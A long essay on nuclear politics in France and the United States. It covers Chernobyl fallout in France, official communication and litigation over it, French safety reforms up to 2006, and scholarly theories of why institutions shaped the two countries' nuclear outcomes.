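Most French people thought a similar accident could happen in their country, but this did not turn more of them against the nuclear programme, perhaps because they thought they needed it. France had little oil or gas of its own, and by 1979 the new reactors were well advanced.

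Elsewhere, opposition to nuclear power rose considerably after the accident in Canada and Sweden but hardly changed in Japan or West Germany. West German courts were open to nuclear opponents and French courts were not, so access points do not seem to explain how opinion changed. They can explain only what opponents could do with the support they had. However, the surveys used different questions and intervals, so they can show only the rough direction of change.

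A *natural experiment* is an outside event that strikes several places at once, so that researchers can compare their responses. Three Mile Island is a poor one for comparing France and the United States because it affected them so differently. The United States had a damaged reactor to clean up, frightened residents, a company to punish and a regulator that had failed in public, while France had only news of the accident to respond to. Some of the difference in response would have appeared even if the two countries had had identical institutions.

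Delmas and Heiman's model implies that if the Three Mile Island accident had happened in France, the public would never have found out. A smaller French accident soon provided a partial test. In March 1980 a loose piece of metal blocked the cooling in an old gas-cooled reactor at Saint-Laurent on the Loire, and about 20 kilograms of uranium fuel melted. The accident was not a complete secret, so their prediction goes too far. But the accident drew little national attention, and no presidential commission or parliamentary inquiry followed.

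The election of François Mitterrand in May 1981 gave French opponents of nuclear power their best chance. Many Socialists had criticised the nuclear programme, and the CFDT, the union that had sided with the protesters, was close to the party. The new government dropped a plant planned for Plogoff in Brittany, where local people had fought it for years, and suspended several other projects. After a parliamentary debate that October, it resumed most of the suspended projects and ordered somewhat fewer new reactors than its predecessor had planned. It also abolished PEON, the committee that had set the targets for reactor orders. Delmas and Heiman note, however, that a small group of administrators kept control of nuclear policy.

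## Chernobyl and the slow reform of French nuclear safety, 1986 to 2006

Early on 26 April 1986, a reactor at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a safety test. The reactor had no containment building, and its core melted and spread through the lower parts of the plant. According to ASNR (2026), France's nuclear safety authority, the 50,000 residents of Pripyat, three kilometres away, did not leave until the next day. The wreck released radioactive particles for ten days while the wind kept changing, so the fallout spread over much of Europe. *La contamination de l'air*, an information sheet from the French public institute IRSN, reports that the particles released on 27 April reached France between 30 April and 5 May.

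Unlike Three Mile Island, Chernobyl spread radioactive fallout over France. In *Update to the assessment of radiological consequences in France*, Renaud, Métivier and Blanchardon (2025) estimate that the average person in Brittany received 10 microsieverts from it in 1986, the same as the average dose around Three Mile Island in 1979. The average was a few hundred microsieverts in the worst-affected parts of eastern France. It reached 1,000 in eight municipalities in eastern Corsica and inland from Nice, where heavy rain had washed the particles to the ground. This is still only about a third of what French people receive each year from natural sources. But in most of the country the dose came mainly through food, and radioactive iodine from food collects in the thyroid gland. Renaud and colleagues estimate that the highest average thyroid doses for children aged one and two were about 7,000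 microsieverts.

### What the French authorities said and left out

The Central Service for Protection against Ionising Radiation (SCPRI), which answered to the health and labour ministries, was responsible for measuring the fallout. The radiologist Pierre Pellerin had founded it in 1956 and still headed it. The government also left it to him to inform the public, and he was reassuring from the start. On 29 April he said on television that not even the Scandinavians, who had detected the fallout first, were in danger.

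On 30 April the SCPRI announced that the first fallout was arriving and was harmless. ASN, the regulator France later created, says in its history that only a few news outlets reported this, and not until 2 May, because 1 May was a public holiday. In another statement on 2 May, quoted by Enerzine, Pellerin advised against taking iodine to protect the thyroid and said the increase in radioactivity would have to be ten thousand or a hundred thousand times larger to cause significant health problems.

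The Ministry of Agriculture went further on 6 May, announcing that French soil was far enough from Chernobyl to have been "completely spared by the radioactive fallout". The next sentence of the press release mentioned a recorded increase in radioactivity. A television weather presenter had also told viewers that high pressure from the Azores should protect the country for the next few days.

These statements led to the legend that the authorities had told the French that the cloud "stopped at the border". ASN maintains that no minister, scientist or journalist ever said this. It traces the phrase to Pellerin's ambiguous remark that measurements were not necessarily the same on either side of the border. Schmitt, who defends Pellerin in *Le nuage de Tchernobyl*, blames critics who attributed the agriculture ministry's sentence to him. Both explanations may be right. Forty years after the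 accident, La Gazette Nucléaire (2026), a magazine critical of the industry, still attributed the claim to the authorities of the time.

Pellerin sued people who accused him of saying that the cloud had not crossed the border. One was Noël Mamère, a Green politician who had presented the television news in 1986. In 1999 Mamère said on a talk show that Pellerin, a "sinister character", had kept saying this. French courts convicted Mamère of defamation. The Paris Court of Appeal pointed out that Pellerin had reported a rise in radioactivity, which obviously meant that the cloud had arrived.

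The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Mamère v. France* (2006) found that the conviction had violated Mamère's freedom of expression. The judges objected that French law had barred him from trying to prove his claim because the events were more than ten years old, and they held that public debate allows some exaggeration. They did not find that Pellerin had spoken the famous words. They also wrote that officials who need the public's confidence must help to win it, for example by being cautious when they say how dangerous something is.

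The SCPRI's omissions were more serious. Two experts working for a French investigating judge examined its sealed records and reported in a 2005 summary that it had very quickly received detailed local measurements. It also knew that its filters caught only a small part of the radioactive iodine, so the true levels were well above its readings. The experts concluded that it had concealed some values and released others in a mixture of units that even specialists found hard to compare. It also published averages for whole regions, which hid the "leopard spots" where rain had concentrated the fallout.

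Some of this may have been ignorance rather than concealment. The government later asked André Aurengo, a professor of nuclear medicine, to review the evidence. His *Rapport sur les conséquences de l'accident de Tchernobyl en France* (2006) found that the SCPRI's maps of May and June 1986 used only 80 samples of soil and plants. That was very few for such patchy fallout, especially in Corsica and Provence. But the SCPRI could have told the public how little it knew about those places.

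The judge's experts also wrote that the SCPRI had hidden quantities of radioactive material that were dangerous to foetuses and young children. The 2025 dose estimates make such a danger unlikely for most of the population. But they are based on typical diets, and a family that lived on its own milk and vegetables in a patch of heavy fallout could have received higher doses. Pellerin's judgement that most people needed no protection is now easier to defend than the way he presented it.

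### Protest in four countries

Chernobyl is closer to a natural experiment than Three Mile Island, because its fallout crossed many borders within days. In *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue*, Koopmans and Duyvendak (1995) used it to test the idea that people protest when an event suddenly gives them a serious grievance. An earlier study had found a strong increase in antinuclear protest around Harrisburg after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. If such a grievance were enough to cause protest, neighbouring countries exposed to the same fallout should have reacted similarly.

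Koopmans and Duyvendak compared antinuclear protests in West Germany, France, Switzerland and the Netherlands. They recorded the protests that one national newspaper in each country (*Le Monde* for France) reported between 1975 and 1989, with the number of participants. Where estimates of a crowd differed, they used the highest, which usually came from the organisers. They reasoned that organisers probably exaggerate about equally everywhere, so the figures would still be comparable.

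In the four months after the accident, protest surged in West Germany, with mass demonstrations, blockades and sabotage of electricity pylons. In Switzerland the number of protests rose only a little, but a few large demonstrations raised participation substantially. France also had slightly more protests, but no significant increase in participation. The Netherlands had no increase in protests, and its few rallies drew only dozens of people. Germans demonstrated in Saarbrücken against the French power station at Cattenom, but nobody challenged it in France.

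German and French officials differed just as much. In Kehl, on the German bank of the Rhine, the authorities kept children off the grass, and lettuces were left uneaten in the fields. Across the river, around Strasbourg, French authorities declared very similar lettuces harmless.

Koopmans and Duyvendak explain the German surge by what was already happening in German politics. A campaign against a nuclear fuel reprocessing plant at Wackersdorf, in Bavaria, had been growing since 1985 and drew 80,000 people to a demonstration less than a month before the accident. The Social Democrats, the main opposition party, had opposed the plant since 1984, and in the autumn of 1986 they called for an end to nuclear power within ten years. Even some members of the governing parties expressed doubts. West Germany was also a federation, so the federal government, which had announced that there was no acute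 danger, could not stop states and towns from banning fresh vegetables or closing playgrounds.

The French movement, by contrast, had been weak since the Socialists resumed the nuclear programme in 1981, and every major party still supported reactors. The Dutch government, facing an election, quickly postponed a decision on new plants, which left protesters without a target. Swiss protesters had a target, the planned power station at Kaiseraugst, until their government postponed it too in October. Koopmans and Duyvendak conclude that the grievance mattered less than the *political opportunity structure*, the features of a political system that make it easier or harder for a protest movement to be heard and to block policy.

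The obvious objection is that the countries received different amounts of fallout. Koopmans and Duyvendak cite OECD figures in which average doses were intermediate in West Germany and Switzerland but relatively small in France and the Netherlands. Participation rose only in the two countries with higher doses, so in this small sample the dose predicts the result about as well as politics does. Koopmans and Duyvendak reply that doses varied even more within countries and that nobody could make a reliable assessment in the first weeks. Some French regions recorded radiation up to 400 times the normal level.

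That reply is only partly convincing, since people could have been reacting to early reports of average levels, even if those reports were unreliable. Particular places provide better support. Brokdorf, in northern Germany, received little fallout but had mass demonstrations against its reactor, and the lettuces at Kehl and Strasbourg had grown under nearly the same cloud.

Koopmans and Duyvendak also compared public opinion in eight countries with how much of its nuclear plans each government had carried out. In the table, net opposition is the percentage of people who found the risks of nuclear power unacceptable minus the percentage who found it worthwhile. The Swiss figures come from referendums in 1979 and 1990.

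| Country | Net opposition, 1978 | Net opposition, 1987 | Nuclear share of electricity in 1988, as % of the share planned in 1974 | Protesters per million people, 1975–89 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 2 | −3 | 103 | 9,000 |
| Belgium | 12 | 6 | 132 | – |
| Switzerland | −2 | 10 | 84 | 24,000 |
| West Germany | 11 | 19 | 72 | 26,000 |
| United Kingdom | −32 | 1 | 44 | – |
| Netherlands | 26 | 27 | 11 | 15,000 |
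| Denmark | −3 | 49 | 0 | – |
| Italy | −24 | 46 | 0 | – |

Opposition fell only in France and Belgium, where governments had built everything they planned. Koopmans and Duyvendak infer that opinion followed policy. People who saw no chance of stopping reactors came to accept them, while people in countries that had abandoned reactors took that decision as proof of their danger. Protest was highest in West Germany and Switzerland, where opponents had won some but not all of their battles, so protest seemed both necessary and worthwhile.

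The first inference may be right for France, where opposition was already declining before Three Mile Island. It does not fit Italy, where Chernobyl seems to have changed public opinion before it changed policy. Italian voters rejected nuclear power in a referendum in November 1987, and the government gave it up afterwards.

Koopmans and Duyvendak go too far when they repeat the border legend as fact and write that the state convinced the French population of it. They cite no survey showing that people believed it. In 1979 very few French people believed their country was immune from accidents, and by mid-May 1986 the newspaper *Libération* was accusing the authorities of lying. The French government faced criticism, but no major party took it up, and no regional government had the power to act on it.

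### Independent measurements and a criminal case

People who distrusted the SCPRI began to measure radioactivity themselves. In 1986 they founded the Commission for Independent Research and Information on Radioactivity (CRIIRAD), an association with its own laboratory in Valence. Members' subscriptions and commissioned studies fund its work. France had no licensing hearings where CRIIRAD could present its results, so it took them directly to the public.

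CRIIRAD's largest project was a map of the fallout. A later edition, *Atlas des contaminations radioactives* (Paris, 2009), introduces the map with the question of whether the "Chernobyl lie" was a myth. The atlas estimated that in May 1986 some places, including Strasbourg and Ghisonaccia in Corsica, had more than 30,000 becquerels of radioactive caesium per square metre. (A becquerel is one radioactive decay per second.) On 7 May 1986 the SCPRI had reported deposits of less than 1,000. In 2005, almost twenty years later, the state's own experts published estimates similar to CRIIRAD's.

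In March 2001, fifteen years after the accident, people with thyroid cancer, an association of thyroid patients and CRIIRAD filed a criminal complaint accusing the authorities of failing to protect the population. They had few other options. The government told the Assemblée nationale that France's 1968 law on nuclear liability could not deal with claims over fallout from Chernobyl. In France, however, people who say that a crime has harmed them can have an investigating judge open an inquiry. The judge in this case could seize documents, and the SCPRI's records reached outside experts through this inquiry.

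On 31 May 2006 the judge placed Pellerin, then 82, under formal investigation for "aggravated deception". Science's *Vingt Ans Après Tchernobyl, Des Retombées Judiciaires Tardives* (2006) reported that the memory of Chernobyl was fading in most of Western Europe but the argument was still fierce in France.

The case failed because the patients could not prove that the fallout had made them ill. According to ASNR (2026), thyroid cancer in people exposed as children or adolescents is the main proven health effect of Chernobyl's fallout, but most of the French complainants had been adults in 1986. French doctors were diagnosing three times as many thyroid cancers as in 1975, but the increase had not accelerated after the accident, and better screening could explain much of it.

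In September 2011 the Paris appeal court dismissed the case. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Le nuage s'évapore en un non-lieu* reports the prosecution's argument that the scientific studies consistently found no measurable effect on health in France. The prosecutor had also found no hard proof that Pellerin deliberately misled the public, according to the Kyiv Post's *Paris court drops case on Chernobyl fallout*. France's highest criminal court confirmed the dismissal in November 2012, and Pellerin died a few months later.

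An effect can exist even if it is too small to measure. Prescrire (2002), a French medical journal, reported an official calculation that the fallout would cause between 7 and 55 thyroid cancers in eastern France from 1991 to 2015 among people who had been under 15 at the time. Nobody could have identified which patients had those cancers. The dismissal angered people in Corsica, where the regional assembly had set up its own commission on Chernobyl and decided to continue its work.

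### Superphénix and the 1997 coalition

*The Conflict over Nuclear Energy*, a comparative study of Western Europe, argues that neither critical public opinion nor large protests are enough to change a country's nuclear policy. The closure of Superphénix, the fast breeder reactor at Creys-Malville where a protester had died in 1977, is a good example. The reactor began to supply electricity in 1986, but technical faults and licensing disputes kept it shut for much of the next decade.

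Opponents of Superphénix finally secured its closure through an election. In January 1997 the Socialists and the Greens made an electoral pact that included closing the reactor. The left won that spring, the Greens entered the National Assembly for the first time, and their leader, Dominique Voynet, became environment minister. In June the new prime minister, Lionel Jospin, announced that Superphénix would close because it cost too much.

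The Conseil d'État had already annulled the decree that allowed Superphénix to restart. It ruled in February 1997 that the government had changed the reactor's purpose from producing power to research without a new public inquiry. Twenty years earlier the same court had refused to let procedural faults delay the nuclear programme. By 1997, though, Superphénix was expensive and unlike the rest of France's reactors, and closing it was an easy concession to the Greens. The coalition kept EDF's water-cooled reactors running, which produced most of the country's electricity.

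### Separating the experts and the regulator

In 1994, eight years after the accident, the government replaced the SCPRI with a new radiation protection office, OPRI. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Décès du Pr Pierre Pellerin*, Pellerin had run the SCPRI for 37 years, so he stayed in charge until about 1993. The government seems to have waited for him to retire before replacing the service.

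The engineers who assessed reactor safety still worked for the CEA, the body that promoted nuclear technology. In 2001 parliament voted to take their institute, the IPSN, out of the CEA and merge it with OPRI. The new Institute for Radiation Protection and Nuclear Safety (IRSN) began work in 2002, 27 years after the United States broke up the AEC over the same conflict of interest.

The two bodies that merged to form IRSN disagreed about the fallout from Chernobyl. In January 2002, before the merger, their representatives clashed at a public meeting in Corsica over a European atlas of the fallout, and ministers asked Aurengo to review the data. In March 2003 IRSN presented the existing maps to Aurengo's working group as its official position. A few weeks later, other IRSN staff gave the press a new map based on rainfall, which became the official position instead. Aurengo found that the new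 map's method could overestimate the fallout in Corsica by a factor of more than three. He concluded that France still had no map with reliable figures for the fallout on its soil.

IRSN advised on safety, but the officials who made the decisions still reported to ministers. The law of 13 June 2006 on nuclear transparency and safety changed this by creating ASN, an independent authority led by five commissioners, much like the American NRC. The president appointed three commissioners and the heads of the two chambers of parliament appointed one each, all for non-renewable six-year terms.

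The law also gave the public a right to obtain safety information from nuclear operators and gave the local committees that followed each plant a legal basis. The government still decided whether to authorise a new plant. Outsiders could now read much more about reactor safety, but they had nothing like an American licensing hearing at which to challenge it.

### Whether Chernobyl caused the reforms

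ASN's history attributes a series of emergency measures to the accident. A 1989 circular set out how government bodies should coordinate in an accident. In 1990 the SCPRI set up an automatic network to measure radiation around the country, and the authorities began emergency exercises. From 1997 they gave out iodine tablets to people living near nuclear plants. These measures dealt with weaknesses that were obvious in May 1986, and most came within four years, so Chernobyl is the most likely cause.

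Tillement and Borraz, in *Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima*, describe the 2006 law as an emblematic result of the changes that began with Chernobyl. They are probably right that the accident discredited the old reliance on the state's experts, but the law came twenty years later, and other events in between had the same effect.

The most important was the contaminated-blood affair. In 1985 France's national blood transfusion centre kept supplying haemophiliacs with products it knew contained HIV. The scandal broke in 1991, and a court convicted the centre's director the following year. Three former ministers stood trial in 1999. French politicians concluded from the affair that an organisation should not judge the safety of its own products, and during the 1990s they created separate agencies for medicines, food safety and disease surveillance.

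IRSN fits this pattern, since the 2001 law that created it was mainly about another new agency, for environmental health. The contaminated-blood affair also influenced the thyroid case, because Marie-Odile Bertella-Geffroy, the judge who investigated Pellerin, had worked on both. The SCPRI had handled Chernobyl badly, but ministers began to fear that their experts might be withholding information only after the blood scandal, which killed many people.

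European and international rules are harder to separate from Chernobyl because the accident prompted several of them. A 1989 European directive required governments to tell the public how it would be protected in a radiation emergency. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which ASN also attributes to the accident, followed in 1994. It obliges countries to keep regulation separate from promotion and to submit reports for review by other countries. French officials had opposed international safety rules in 1979, so accepting the convention was a change of position. The European directive requiring each member state to have an independent nuclear regulator dates from 2009, too late to explain the French law.

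Domestic politics determined the timing. Voynet's ministry prepared a transparency bill while the Greens were in government, but parliament had not passed it when the left lost power in 2002. A conservative government that wanted more reactors later revived the bill. In May 2006 EDF decided to build a new reactor at Flamanville, and parliament passed the transparency law the following month.

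## Theories of why institutions made the difference, 1981 to 2001

French and American opponents of nuclear power wanted much the same thing and had comparable public support for most of the 1970s, but utilities stopped ordering reactors only in the United States. Between 1981 and 2001, scholars proposed several explanations, most of which start from institutions. The scholars disagreed about whether American opponents succeeded because they could reach decision-makers or because the American government had trouble carrying out its decisions. James Jasper doubted that institutions could explain the difference without the beliefs and choices of the people who ran them.

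### Access to decisions and the power to carry them out

Dorothy Nelkin and Michael Pollak studied protest in France and West Germany for their book *The Atom Besieged* (1981). They argued that the difference between the two countries was whether critics had official channels for delaying a decision. Nelkin summarised the argument in *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe*, an article for *Resources*.

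The West German federal government wanted to build a plant at Gorleben, in the state of Lower Saxony, to reprocess nuclear fuel and dispose of the waste. Just after the Three Mile Island accident, more than 50,000 people demonstrated against the plant, and the state's prime minister, Ernst Albrecht, declared that his government could not go ahead given such opposition. Albrecht could refuse because he led an elected state government, whereas the official who ran a French public inquiry worked for the central government and could not.

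Nelkin also cites French polls taken after Three Mile Island, in which more than 75% of those interviewed thought that a similar accident could happen in France and that the public would not hear the truth about it. Even so, 45% wanted the nuclear programme to continue and 37% opposed it. Nelkin attributes this to resignation, since few people expected to influence a policy that the central administration had settled. Koopmans and Duyvendak later argued something similar. This explanation is hard to prove, because some of the 45% may simply have wanted the electricity.

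Access to decision-makers does not by itself explain the outcome in Sweden. Opponents of nuclear power had a sympathetic party in government and then a national referendum in 1980, but they lost the vote. The option of building six more reactors narrowly came first, with 39.4%.

Kitschelt (1986), in *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest*, dealt with this by adding a second dimension. He sorted four democracies by how open the state was to outside demands and how well it could carry out its policies. Openness mainly shapes how opponents behave, while the capacity to carry out policy mainly shapes what happens to the policy. Opponents who can get a hearing have less reason to occupy a building site.

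| | Open to demands | Closed to demands |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong capacity to carry out policy** | *Sweden.* Opponents work through official channels, win new rights to take part, and policy changes substantially. | *France.* Opponents confront the state and gain few rights. Any reform is limited and comes from the elite. |
| **Weak capacity to carry out policy** | *United States.* Opponents work through official channels and win new rights to take part, but policy tends towards stalemate. | *West Germany.* Opponents use both methods and gain few rights. Policy tends towards stalemate. |

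Kitschelt's figures on construction delays allow a rough check. For reactors originally due between 1976 and 1980, the average delay by the early 1980s was 74 months in the United States, 42 in West Germany, 17 in Sweden and 16 in France. The delays follow capacity much more closely than openness, since Sweden and France differ in openness but had almost the same delays. The French state's ability to finish what it started may therefore have mattered at least as much as its exclusion of critics.

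But four countries are very few for a theory with two dimensions, and two of them are hard to place. West Germany is an odd example of a closed state because its courts had imposed a moratorium on new reactors. It counts as closed only if independent courts are treated as a weakness in carrying out policy instead of as a form of access. Kriesi, in *The Political Opportunity Structure of New Social Movements*, considers the German state fairly open because of its federal structure and strong judiciary, and describes Sweden as centralised, with few regional or local access points. He also objects that Kitschelt mixed formal institutions with the balance of power between parties and other groups, which can change much faster.

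Kriesi sees the two dimensions as largely one, because federalism and separate branches of government give outsiders more places to intervene and also make it harder for a government to act. Such a state lets a movement block things but is poor at delivering new policies the movement wants. This fits the American outcome well, since opponents helped stop individual reactors but never got a national decision to give up nuclear power.

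Kitschelt also considered an economic explanation, that France protected its nuclear programme because it had no energy companies strong enough to defend themselves, while the United States could rely on its industry to defend itself. This fits those two countries, but West Germany and Sweden also had fairly weak energy industries, and both retreated from an all-out commitment to nuclear power.

### Managers, beliefs and lawyers

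Jasper (1990), in *Nuclear Politics*, pointed out that France, Sweden and the United States had very similar nuclear policies at the time of the 1973–74 oil crisis and diverged only afterwards. This is hard to explain with a purely structural theory, because the French and American constitutions had differed just as much when the policies were alike. Jasper accepted that structures mattered but also gave weight to cultural meanings, individual biographies and the freedom of elites to choose.

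Jasper's best evidence is in *French Lessons*, an earlier article in Resources, which compares companies within the United States. Commonwealth Edison of Chicago, Duke Power, and Florida Power and Light built reactors almost as cheaply as the French did. They faced the same federal regulator and courts as the utilities whose projects failed. Citing a 1984 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, Jasper concluded that poor management and construction had caused far more of the costly delays than opponents or regulators had. Some utilities also deliberately slowed construction because they no longer expected to need the electricity, and publicly blamed the regulator.

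The variety of American designs was partly a choice too. By 1974 each of the four American reactor makers had at least thirty orders, more than the whole French programme at the time, so any of them could have standardised its product, but they competed by customising reactors. EDF had changed even though the institutions around it were stable. Jasper thought that twenty years earlier its attitude to reactors had been much like that of American utilities, and that its programme had been as inefficient and potentially as unsafe as theirs.

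Jasper was also less impressed than others by the speed of French decisions. The freedom from opposition that let France commit so quickly in 1974 also let it build more reactors than it needed. France exported 5 to 10% of its electricity, which it had never planned to do, and neglected energy conservation, which Jasper thought would have been much cheaper.

Jasper's comparison shows that cheap reactors were possible under American institutions, but institutions may still have mattered. The three successful utilities may have faced weaker local opposition or friendlier state commissions, and Jasper does not compare them on those points. France also had only one utility, so one well-run company was enough to make the whole programme work, whereas some of the dozens of American utilities were bound to manage their projects badly.

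The law professor and political scientist Robert Kagan coined the term *adversarial legalism* for a different peculiarity of the United States. As Hilson (2017) explains it, American policymaking routinely involves challenges in the courts. Policy develops through lawsuits, formal rules and disputes between lawyers, whereas officials in other countries might settle the matter among themselves. If this theory is right, American reactors were slow and expensive to build for reasons that would also affect other contested projects in the United States.

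Adversarial legalism also explains how litigation could matter even when courts left nuclear licences in place, since a lawsuit can be costly for a company that wins it. Kitschelt notes that no appeals court in the United States or West Germany had ever permanently revoked a nuclear licence, and thinks that Nelkin and Pollak, among others, overestimated the importance of litigation. The next account models how lawsuits can be costly even when they fail.

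### Delmas and Heiman's two games

Delmas and Heiman began with a puzzle about credible commitment, a state's ability to make promises that investors believe. The economists Brian Levy and Pablo Spiller had argued that divided government and independent courts strengthen this ability. Their argument implies that the United States should have been a safer place than France to invest in a reactor, and Delmas and Heiman agree that it was until opponents organised.

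They attribute the reversal to the opportunities that the same checks give opponents to intervene. Checks and balances protect an investor who only needs the government to leave things as they are. But a utility with a half-built reactor needs the government to grant an operating licence and approve higher prices, and every additional check gives opponents another chance to block these decisions.

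To show how this works, Delmas and Heiman placed every possible nuclear policy on a single line from most pro-nuclear to most anti-nuclear. Each player has a preferred point on the line and wants the final policy to be as close to it as possible. In the American game the players move in a fixed order:

1. The regulator (the AEC, and later the NRC) proposes a policy.
2. Congress reviews it and, if necessary, adjusts it.
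3. The courts interpret what Congress wanted and adjust the policy again.
4. Congress reviews what the courts have done.

Passing a law takes time and effort, so Congress tolerates a range of policies around the one it prefers. The judges know this. If their own preferred policy is inside the range, they can impose it without Congress reversing it. If it is more anti-nuclear than anything Congress will tolerate, they go only as far as the edge of the range, since Congress would reverse anything beyond it.

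Suppose the line runs from 0, the most pro-nuclear policy, to 10, the most anti-nuclear. Call Congress's preferred point *C*, the distance it tolerates on either side *w*, and the courts' preferred point *J*. When the courts are more anti-nuclear than Congress, the final policy is the smaller of *J* and *C* + *w*. The values below are invented for illustration.

| Situation | Congress prefers (*C*) | Distance tolerated (*w*) | Courts prefer (*J*) | Final policy |
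|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before organised opposition | 2 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| Congress becomes more anti-nuclear | 4 | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Congress becomes divided | 2 | 2 | 7 | 4 |
| Both | 4 | 2 | 7 | 6 |

The courts want the same policy in every row, but their influence changes with Congress. A more anti-nuclear Congress moves the range towards them. A divided Congress widens it, because its members find it harder to agree on a law overturning a court ruling. Delmas and Heiman think Congress became both more anti-nuclear and more divided in the 1970s, as public opinion changed and a dozen committees took over from the single, pro-nuclear Joint Committee. They add that the courts themselves became more anti-nuclear, which encouraged environmental groups to sue.

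The regulator cannot restore the old policy. In the last row Congress tolerates anything from 2 to 6, so a policy of 1 is no longer acceptable. Environmental groups also watch the regulator and complain to Congress when it favours the industry. Delmas and Heiman compare these complaints to a fire alarm, because Congress learns of a problem without having to look for it.

In the French game, the president and the ministries move first and set the policy. Parliament considers it, the courts review it, and the president checks that the result still meets the government's aims. The government will tolerate a range of policies. Suppose it prefers 1 and will accept anything up to 2. A parliament that prefers 3 gets 2, because the governing party can withhold posts and campaign money from members who insist on more. If protest pushes parliament's preference from 3 to 7, the policy is still 2. The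 courts formally have a turn, but Delmas and Heiman treat them as unable to change the policy. Public opinion can therefore move a long way without affecting the policy, so the French game has the same result before and after the rise of the antinuclear movement.

### What a delay costs

Delmas and Heiman use the NRC's reports to show that lawsuits and rules increased, but their model also requires that this increase hurt the industry. As evidence of harm, they use construction delays and interest costs. Using figures from the sociologist John Campbell, they find that from 1974 to 1984 the average construction delay was 5.5 months for French plants and 33.9 months longer for American ones. Kitschelt's figures, which cover a narrower group of reactors, give a gap of 58 months. The gap is large in both cases, though its size evidently depends on which plants are counted.

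Interest during construction cost $296 per kilowatt of capacity in the United States and $171 in France, 42% less. For a 1,000-megawatt reactor, the difference is $125 million. Delmas and Heiman give these figures for 1987 but cite a 1984 report by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, so the figures must be either forecasts or misdated. Delmas and Heiman report that interest rose from less than 10% of the cost of an American plant in 1973 to 30% in 1992. In France it stayed below 25% in the early 1970s and later fell.

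Interest alone can make a delay this damaging. Suppose a utility has already spent all the capital for a plant and pays 10% annual interest when a dispute delays the opening by 33.9 months, or 2.825 years. Its debt grows by a factor of 1.10^2.825, or about 1.31, so the delay adds roughly 31% to the cost of the plant without any further construction. For a $1 billion plant, that is about $310 million, including around $8 million in the first month.

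This is an illustration, not an estimate of what American utilities lost. Few delays began after a utility had spent everything. If it had spent only half the money, the same delay would add about 15%. If prices had been rising by 7% a year, the delay would have added only about 8% in real terms. Inflation would have helped a utility only if it could raise its own prices to match, and the state commissions often refused to allow it.

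The calculation does explain why delay worked so well for opponents. They only had to keep a case going, which cost them lawyers' fees, while the utility paid interest on hundreds of millions of dollars. Investors could foresee this and ask for a higher return before construction began, so even the threat of a lawsuit was expensive. A utility might also decide that giving up was cheaper than continuing. Delmas and Heiman cite a study that found that cancelling a nuclear plant was associated with a rise in the company's share price.

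The timing of an access point therefore matters as well as its existence. A delay costs a utility most when the plant is finished but idle, and little before construction starts. The American two-step licence required a second decision when the plant was finished, and the emergency-planning rule added another, which Suffolk County used against Shoreham. The French public inquiry took place before EDF had spent much, so even if it had been able to delay a plant, it would have given opponents less leverage than an American hearing.

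Delmas and Heiman don't separate the part of the 33.9 months that opponents caused from the part that had other causes. They report that the average time to complete the regulatory process rose from 86 months to 122 between 1966 and 1970, before the activist period in their model begins in 1971. Some of the delay must have come from larger and less familiar reactors, an overloaded regulator and the bad management that Jasper describes. The interest figures don't isolate the opponents' effect either, because they also reflect each plant's construction cost and the utilities' borrowing rates.

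### Where the theories fail

Boyle (1998), in *Political Frames and Legal Activity*, found roughly as much antinuclear litigation in France in the 1970s as in West Germany and the United States, and much less in Sweden. This is the most serious factual challenge to Delmas and Heiman, who write that French activists knew they could not win and began few if any legal challenges. French and German opponents sued the state almost exclusively, while Americans sued a wider range of targets. Boyle judged that litigation became critical in changing national policy only in West Germany.

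French opponents could also be persistent. In *Environmental Activism in the Courtroom*, published by the Green European Journal, an opponent of the Superphénix breeder reactor describes challenging the construction work, then the planning permission and local orders, and eventually the decrees that authorised the plant. The Conseil d'État annulled the last of these decrees in 1997. Other scholars may have missed such activity, according to Sellers (1995) in *Litigation as a Local Political Resource*, because people in land-use disputes in France, Germany and the United States used litigation far more regularly in lower courts than in the highest ones.

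The legal scholar Chris Hilson used Boyle's findings to challenge Kitschelt. Kitschelt counted lawsuits among the methods of opponents who work through official channels, so by his theory they should have been common in open states and rare in France. In *Critiquing Kitschelt*, Hilson argues that Kitschelt was wrong about how much the French litigated and that his theoretical framework therefore fails. Hilson proposes looking instead at the *legal opportunity structure*, the features of a legal system that make it easier or harder to bring a case and win it. Hilson's later paper on six countries, *The Movement Against Nuclear Power in the 1970s* (2017), concludes that legal opportunity structure explains litigation better. It explains protest by political opportunities rather than fixed structures.

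Hilson's evidence undermines Kitschelt's account of how opponents chose their methods, but Kitschelt's account of outcomes can survive it. If the French sued about as often as the Americans and achieved less, the difference lies in what a lawsuit could do once filed. The two suspensions that French opponents won in the 1970s lasted only three to six months. Hilson's evidence is also a problem for Kagan, since Americans were not unusually eager to sue over nuclear power. It suggests that American litigation was unusual more for its power to delay a plant than for its volume.

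Rucht, in *Campaigns, skirmishes and battles* (1990), compared the United States, France and West Germany and found the idea of opportunity structures too simple to explain the variety of groups, strategies and forms of protest. A single label for a whole country does hide much of this variety. In the United States, opponents could use hearings and courts, but in 1977 the Clamshell Alliance still occupied the site of the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire. Rucht's criticism, like Hilson's, mainly concerns how movements behave, so it does less to weaken the claim that French institutions made it harder for any of these strategies to stop a reactor.

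The industry's decline may also have caused the protests, rather than the reverse. *Political process* theories of this kind assume that protest movements grow when politics gives them an opening. *The origins of the protest movement against nuclear power* argues that in the United States the decline came first. Changes in financial and energy markets threatened the industry in the early 1970s, its political supporters rushed to defend it, and that defence gave people a visible target and a sense of injustice. This fits Seabrook and the growth in lawsuits after 1975, when orders had already dried up. It cannot explain the fights over Bodega Bay, which came before the boom in orders, or Calvert Cliffs, which came while utilities were still ordering many plants.

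Delmas and Heiman's American game has a problem with timing as well. Congress abolished the Joint Committee in 1977, and late in his term President Carter made the 35 liberal appeals court appointments that they mention. Both came after utilities had nearly stopped ordering reactors. The game treats the judiciary as a single player, but in *Vermont Yankee* and the Three Mile Island restart case the Supreme Court overruled the D.C. Circuit, so Congress did not have to discipline that court itself. The game also leaves out the states, although Delmas and Heiman say that the states played a crucial role in bringing the industry down.

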